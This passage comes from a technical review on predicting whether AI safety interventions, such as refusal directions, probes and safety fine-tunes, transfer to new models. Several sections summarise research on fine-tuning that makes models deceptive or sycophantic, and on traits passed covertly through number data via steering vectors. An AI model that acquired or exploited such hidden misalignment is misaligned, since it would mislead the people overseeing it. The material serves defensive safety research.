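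The main limitation for a safety team is that the study predicts abilities rather than safety behavior. A team could replace the five ability scores with measures such as refusal of dangerous requests and refusal of harmless ones, but it would have to test this from scratch. The forecast also covers only eight training steps, while a full safety fine-tune can run for hundreds. In a follow-up on GLM, the trials helped less as training grew longer. Adding trial results to current abilities reduced the forecast error by 45% at four steps, 37% at eight and 25% at sixteen.

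The four trials together take 32 training steps, as many as four of the real trainings they predict. A team with only one safety recipe would do better to run that recipe briefly on the new model. The trials are worth the compute when a team has more than four candidate recipes or doesn't yet have the real training data.

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, also use a short training run, but theirs is the first 100 steps of the planned fine-tune. They combine ten measurements from that run, such as how steadily the loss falls, with 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates. A model made of decision trees predicts the final score from these. They fitted it on past fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 370 others. For scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, 95.1% of predictions were within three percentage points of the actual score.

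That accuracy depends on having many past runs of the same model. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1,300 for Qwen2.5-7B. They fitted a new predictor for Llama-3-8B on 400 runs, and only 73.3% of its predictions were within three points. They say that a predictor fitted on one model should not be expected to work unchanged on a substantially different one. A team that has just received a new model has no such runs, so TuneAhead suits a team that will fine-tune the same model many times.

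### Shared ancestry

Some training data affects only models closely related to the one that generated it. The number lists that transmitted a preference for cats are the clearest case, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the effect to a single vector. The teacher is a model given an instruction such as "You love cats", which shifts its activations by an average vector $v_{\text{teacher}}$. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations by another vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, which becomes more aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ as training continues.

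Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the untrained model reproduced much of the trait. Undoing the shift along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it generated the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

Adding a vector changes everything a model writes, including the numbers it chooses, and some of these changes are specific to that model. A student that starts as the same model can predict the numbers better by learning the same vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. In an unrelated model, the vector for cats affects numbers differently, so learning it doesn't help predict them.

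The researchers checked this with the relative reduction in loss,

$$\frac{L_0 - L_s}{L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is a model's average loss on a text without steering and $L_s$ is its loss with its own trait vector added. If steering lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the reduction is 5%. For Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, steering helped most reliably on text that the same model had written. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. Between two OLMo models from the same family, steering helped in every setting.

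A team could apply this calculation to its safety data. It would add a small amount of the new model's native refusal direction to the model's activations and check whether the loss on the training answers falls. If it does, training on that data would tend to move the model in that direction. The check needs no training, but nobody has tested it as a forecast for refusal. It would be most informative when the old model wrote the safety examples, because some of their effect might then depend on the two models' shared ancestry.

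Steering also helped predict which traits students would learn. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest effect of steering had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how often the trained student named the animal. Students did not learn the four animals that steering never produced. These results come from LoRA training, and subliminal learning did not occur when the researchers trained all the weights.

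*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished chat model. This is a reason to expect related models to respond similarly to a safety fine-tune, but it does not guarantee that they will, since the checkpoints that relearned safety at different speeds came from the same base model.

### One recipe on several models

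The studies that have tested one fine-tuning recipe on the most models are about emergent misalignment, in which the training makes a model less safe. They show how much models can differ in their response to the same training, though a model that is easily made less safe won't necessarily respond as readily to a safety fine-tune.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, on topics outside the training data. If the rate of a behaviour rises from $r_0$ to $r_1$, its shift is

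$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0},$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
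| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

A forecast based on model family would have worked well within a generation but badly across generations. The two Gemma-3 models changed almost identically, and the two Qwen3 models changed similarly, but the newer Gemma and Qwen models changed far less. Gemma-4 has a low average despite a large shift in deception, so a forecast has to specify which behaviour it covers. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability.

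The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training recipe more than the model's values. LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism that the recipe didn't target. Domingues and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation. Persona projection would probably have missed this limitation, since its score compares training answers with the model's own and doesn't depend on which weights the training can change. A short trial with the same LoRA settings would have been more likely to reveal it.

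Model size is a less reliable guide. Across these eight models, its rank correlation with the average shift is −0.12. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on insecure code. Its models went up to 671 billion parameters, and only the two chat models above 200 billion became misaligned in both training runs. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion, so both results can be right. The result also depends on the choice of test, since Syed's four small models all began to put code into unrelated answers after similar training.

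Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model twice with different random seeds, and three of the 12 open models became significantly misaligned in one run but not the other. No measurement of the starting model could have predicted both results, because both runs started from the same model. A forecast for a fine-tune should therefore give a probability or a range, and the team needs at least two training runs to judge it. Domingues and colleagues used one run per combination, so some of the differences in their table may be due to chance.

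Short trials can miss harm that appears late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 without becoming significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. By the end of training, it was the most misaligned open model in the study. Those first eight steps used about 1,000 examples, compared with 32 in each of Liu and colleagues' trials. Anyone forecasting from a trial that short would very likely have predicted no harm.

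The type of training also affects how much the starting model matters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI models on bad advice, with and without earlier safety training. The two versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning, the version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If a team moves a recipe from supervised training to reinforcement learning, its earlier results across models may not apply.

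They also found a sparse-autoencoder feature for a toxic persona that sometimes became more active before their tests detected any misalignment. A team could track a similar feature or persona vector across saved checkpoints of a pilot run on the new model, and extend the run if the signal is still changing at the end. It would need to set the alarm threshold separately for each model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits across several models and found the same broad grouping of good and bad traits in each, but the grouping was much clearer in Gemma than in Qwen.

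## Judging a forecast and deciding whether to rely on it

A team can combine the measurements described so far into a *forecaster*, a rule or small fitted model that gives the probability that an intervention will work on a new model. Before relying on one, the team needs to know how often it is right about models that were not used to build it, and what consequences its mistakes would have.

### Freezing predictions and holding out a family

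A forecaster looks better than it is if people adjust it after seeing the results. To guard against this during development, Liu and colleagues' software for their fine-tuning study saved each set of predictions before opening the held-out family's results. It saved them with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. A dated file would be enough for most teams, provided it includes the layer, the dose and the result that will count as success.

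The test models should come from a family that wasn't used to fit the forecaster. If a team holds out source-target pairs at random, the forecaster has usually seen the same target paired with other sources. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends models for a given task, notes that its own random splits test only models from the population it was trained on. Its harder test holds out whole families and uses separate models to decide when to stop training.

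Holding out a model family takes some care when the data are pairs of models. Suppose a team tests its forecaster on the 11 chat models of the 110-pair study and holds out the three Gemma models. It fits the forecaster on the 56 ordered pairs among the other eight models, then scores it on the 24 pairs with one of those eight as the source and a Gemma model as the target. It drops the 30 pairs with a Gemma model as the source, because a team rarely has a validated intervention from a family that is new to it.

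Each model family needs its own score, because an average across families can hide a large error in one of them. In development, one of Liu and colleagues' forecasts used both the trial trainings and current abilities. Its typical error was 0.9 for Qwen, 3.6 for OLMo and 13.9 for Mistral, so Mistral accounted for 93% of the total squared error. An interval computed within one family can also be far too narrow to apply to others. On GLM, the mixture forecast cut the squared error by 78.3% compared with the forecast from current abilities. The interval was 78.1% to 78.5%, but it reflected only the variation among three training runs of one model. On Granite, the cut was 70.7%.

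### Scoring direction, size and probability

Plain accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a forecast predicts the direction of a change. On GLM, 169 of the 184 changes that were large enough to judge were increases, so always predicting an increase would have been right 92% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on increases and the accuracy on decreases, so the same strategy would score 50%.

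To judge forecasts of size, the team can report the average error in percentage points and check how often the result fell inside the stated interval. It should score both the carried effect and recovery.

Probabilities need a different score. A forecaster is *calibrated* if interventions given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell successes from failures:

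$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for one success followed by two failures score (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.25. Lower is better, and always forecasting the overall success rate $q$ scores $q(1-q)$.

That last number can be hard to beat. When Armstrong and colleagues added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data, 97% of runs recovered at least 80% of the native refusal effect. Forecasting a 97% chance of reaching that threshold for every run would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.029, but it would never identify a failure in advance.

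Results from a handful of models can't show whether forecasts are well calibrated. Even if an intervention has a true 80% chance of working on each of ten independent models, it will work on six or fewer about 12% of the time.

### Baselines that take no measurement

The first baseline a forecast should beat is the average success rate, which is stronger than it looks. Liu and colleagues also tested how often each method picked the best of four trainings for a given goal. In development, averaging the earlier families' responses picked the best one 57% of the time, more often than any forecast based on trial trainings.

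Another baseline is to predict success from which behaviour is involved. In Nadaf's word tasks, this worked far better than predicting from vector similarity. A team should therefore check that a diagnostic improves on each behaviour's past success rate before trusting it. Baselines for a comparison across models should also include model size, because a fixed ranking based mostly on size beat every transferability score that Singh and colleagues tested.

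Which model is the target also matters. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, average refusal recovery ranged from 28% to 69% across sources and varied even more across targets. A forecast can't use the target's average as a baseline if nobody has tried that model. But once the team has carried one intervention into the new model, the result may help forecast the next, and the team can check on its older models whether results for different interventions tend to be correlated.

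### Why 110 pairs are not 110 independent cases

Each model in the 110-pair study appears in 20 pairs, ten times as the source and ten times as the target. If something about a model makes it a poor target, all ten transfers into it suffer together. One can write the recovery from source $i$ to target $j$ as

$$R_{ij} = \mu + s_i + t_j + e_{ij},$$

with an overall average $\mu$, an effect of the source, an effect of the target and a remainder specific to the pair. If these effects are independent, the average over all ordered pairs of $M$ models has the variance

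$$\frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)}.$$

This formula adapts one that Tieman and Markou (2026) give for pairs without a direction in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Only the second term shrinks with the number of pairs. Suppose each of the three effects has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 11 models, the standard error of the average is 4.4 points, but treating the 110 pairs as independent would give 1.7. The average of the 110 pairs is about as precise as an average of 16 independent ones.

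Real data can depend heavily on individual models. Tieman and Markou studied how often two language models give the same wrong answer, using 703 pairs from 38 models. Properties of single models accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation.

The remedy is to resample models. The team draws 11 models at random with replacement, keeps the pairs among them, weights each pair by how often its two models came up, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. Armstrong and colleagues computed intervals this way and also by resampling pairs:

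| Map fitted on ordinary questions | Average recovery | Interval, resampling pairs | Interval, resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding refusal | 54% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% |
| Correctness on ARC | 16% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% |

Resampling models instead of pairs made the intervals two to three times wider. For ARC, it also changed the conclusion, because only the interval from resampling pairs excludes zero.

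Adding models doesn't fix an interval that assumes independence. In simulations from Gueyap Kounga's *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), nominal 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true value 42% of the time with 50 units and 29% of the time with 200, because the intervals shrank faster than the real uncertainty. Resampling whole units raised coverage to between 90% and 94%.

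With 11 models, even the corrected intervals are rough. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) derives a correction for regressions on pairs and shows that it becomes reliable at about 50 to 100 units. The 11 models also come from only five families, and models in a family resemble each other, so resampling individual models may still understate the uncertainty about a new family.

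### A high correlation that doesn't help with the choice

A score can track success across all the recorded transfers and still be useless for a particular decision. In this invented example, a team has three candidate models and fitted maps on three kinds of text. Each cell gives the score, then the recovery.

| Text used to fit the map | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.40, 4% | 0.45, 8% | 0.50, 3% |
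| Ordinary questions | 0.80, 65% | 0.85, 30% | 0.90, 55% |
| Questions and task prompts | 0.96, 98% | 0.98, 103% | 0.99, 99% |

The correlation is 0.91 across all nine cells but −0.28 within the middle row, which is where the team has to choose if it has only ordinary questions. In that row, model C scores highest although A is better, and B scores higher than A even though B's recovery is only 30%.

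The coverage score behaves much like this for refusal, since it tracked recovery across all runs but not across pairs that used the ordinary map. When the pair stayed the same and the map varied, the score's rank correlation with recovery was 0.75. Coverage can therefore help a team to choose prompts for a map, but not to choose between models.

A forecast can also look excellent overall but be badly wrong about a particular model. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted the mathematics scores of many models in languages left out of the fit, and its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the real scores over 768 combinations. Most of the predictable variation came from some languages being harder than others. Language features explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. For example, the forecast for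 Apertus-70B in English was 75%, but the model scored 23%.

### Carrying or rebuilding

Often the best alternative to a forecast is to rebuild the intervention in the target model and see whether it works. Armstrong and colleagues compared carrying an intervention over with rebuilding it from the same prompts. For the version without labels, they used the axis along which the target's activations varied most. The table gives recovery, except for sentiment, where it gives the difference in accuracy from the native probe.

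| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −22.3 points | −12.7 points |
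| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

Carrying saves nothing for refusal, because a good map needs the same harmful and harmless prompts as a rebuilt direction.

Carrying a tool over is worthwhile for correctness and sentiment when the team has no labels for the target model. The carried tools beat anything built on the target without labels, even though the sentiment tool built that way was given the better of its two possible signs. A few labels can remove this advantage. An ARC direction rebuilt with 25 labelled questions recovered 86%, about the same as one carried with 200 unlabelled questions. For sentiment, a probe built on the target with 25 labelled reviews matched one carried with the same reviews. Both tools only read activations, so these results don't show that carrying would help with steering a behaviour that is hard to label.

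A forecast is most likely to save work when testing is expensive, for instance because people have to grade the answers.

### Working out what a wrong forecast costs

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the old intervention will work on the new model. The team can rely on it untested, discard it and develop a replacement, or test it directly. A false "will transfer" costs $F$, a false "will not transfer" costs $W$ in unnecessary development, and a test that always reveals the truth costs $T$. Compared with knowing the answer in advance, the expected costs are

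$$\text{rely: } (1-p)F, \qquad \text{discard: } pW, \qquad \text{test: } T.$$

Testing is the cheapest option when $T$ is below both of the others, which means

$$\frac{T}{W} < p < 1 - \frac{T}{F}.$$

The team should discard the intervention if $p$ is below that range and can rely on the forecast if $p$ is above it. If $T$ exceeds $FW/(F+W)$, the range is empty, and the team should rely on the intervention if $p$ is above $F/(F+W)$ and discard it otherwise.

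The following numbers are invented. A test takes 8 hours of staff time, an unnecessary replacement takes 40, and an ordinary failure discovered after release takes 60. The team should then discard below $p$ = 0.20, rely above 0.87 and test in between. Suppose an update affects 50 interventions, and the forecaster sorts them into three groups:

| Forecast probability | Interventions | Rely | Discard | Test | Rely, if a failure costs 6,000 hours |
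|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 3 | 38 | 8 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 54 | 4 | 8 | 5,400 |

Choosing the action that takes the fewest hours in each row takes 30 × 3 + 10 × 8 + 10 × 4 = 210 hours in total, compared with 400 for testing everything. The forecaster is worth using if it takes less than 3.8 hours per intervention.

These savings depend on the forecasts being well calibrated. If the interventions in the first row actually succeed 80% of the time, relying on each one takes an average of 12 hours instead of 3, and the total rises to 480 hours, which is more than testing everything would have taken.

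Suppose a missed failure is a safety failure, such as a model that helps with crimes its predecessor refused to help with, and the team counts it as a loss of 6,000 hours. The upper threshold rises from 0.87 to 1 − 8/6,000, or 0.9987. The team should then test all 40 interventions in the first two rows, which brings the total to 360 hours. It saves time only by not testing interventions that will probably fail. The team can still use a forecast to decide which tests to run first.

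No current evidence could justify a probability of 0.9987. Even if a forecaster had predicted success for 11 independent models and been right every time, the true failure rate could be as high as 24% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). Ruling out a rate above 0.13% would take about 2,250 consecutive successes.

Real tests also miss some failures. If a test misses a fifth of them and $p$ is 0.9, the expected loss with testing is 8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 6,000 = 128 hours. A test that catches every failure would be worth up to 120 more hours of work.

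### An order for the checks

For a steering direction or probe, the checks can run from least to most work:

1. Write down what will count as success, including the limit on side effects. If the team has labels for the target and can rebuild the intervention quickly, it should do that and go straight to the direct tests.
2. For steering, measure how often the target shows the behaviour unaided, then try the native direction at several depths and strengths if labels allow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers a way to choose which layers to try first, since its score from a single run of the model had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 with how well steering worked at each layer. A low score is no reason to stop, because steering can work where such readings find nothing. If the native direction has no useful effect at any setting, the team should stop trying to carry it and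 look for another intervention.
3. If carrying is still worthwhile, fit the map on unlabelled prompts in the format the intervention will meet, and compute coverage. Low coverage is a reason to collect better prompts before giving up on the target. With several possible sources and no suitable prompts, map KL can help choose among them.
4. Freeze the forecast and run a small pilot, with a random direction and an unrelated carried direction at the same side effect. If the carried direction doesn't clearly beat both, the team should stop. A probe needs a different pilot, which compares its accuracy with chance and resets its threshold on the target.

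For a weight edit, the pilot should make as many changes as the team will eventually need. For a fine-tune, it should use the real recipe and at least two random seeds, and run until the safety measurements stop changing. If the pilot makes the model less safe, or damages its other abilities beyond the agreed limit, the team should stop pursuing that recipe.

An intervention that passes these checks is worth testing in full. Results on Phi-3-mini show how a reasonable forecast can be wrong. Directions carried into Phi-3-mini with the ordinary map recovered between 21% and 69% of the effect of removing refusal, depending on the source. Adding task prompts improves coverage, so a forecaster would have expected recovery to rise, but it fell to between 4% and 13%. Armstrong and colleagues traced the problem to scaling every activation to length 1 before fitting the maps. When they built Phi-3-mini's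 own direction from scaled activations, the model still refused 81% of harmful prompts, compared with 13% when they used unscaled activations.

Before deployment, the team therefore has to test the finished system at the numerical precision and with the chat template and tools that users will have. If the intervention adds refusal, the team should test it on new harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the ordinary tasks users depend on. If the intervention uses a probe, the team should also check how often it raises false alarms on real traffic. The team should repeat these tests after every update to the model.
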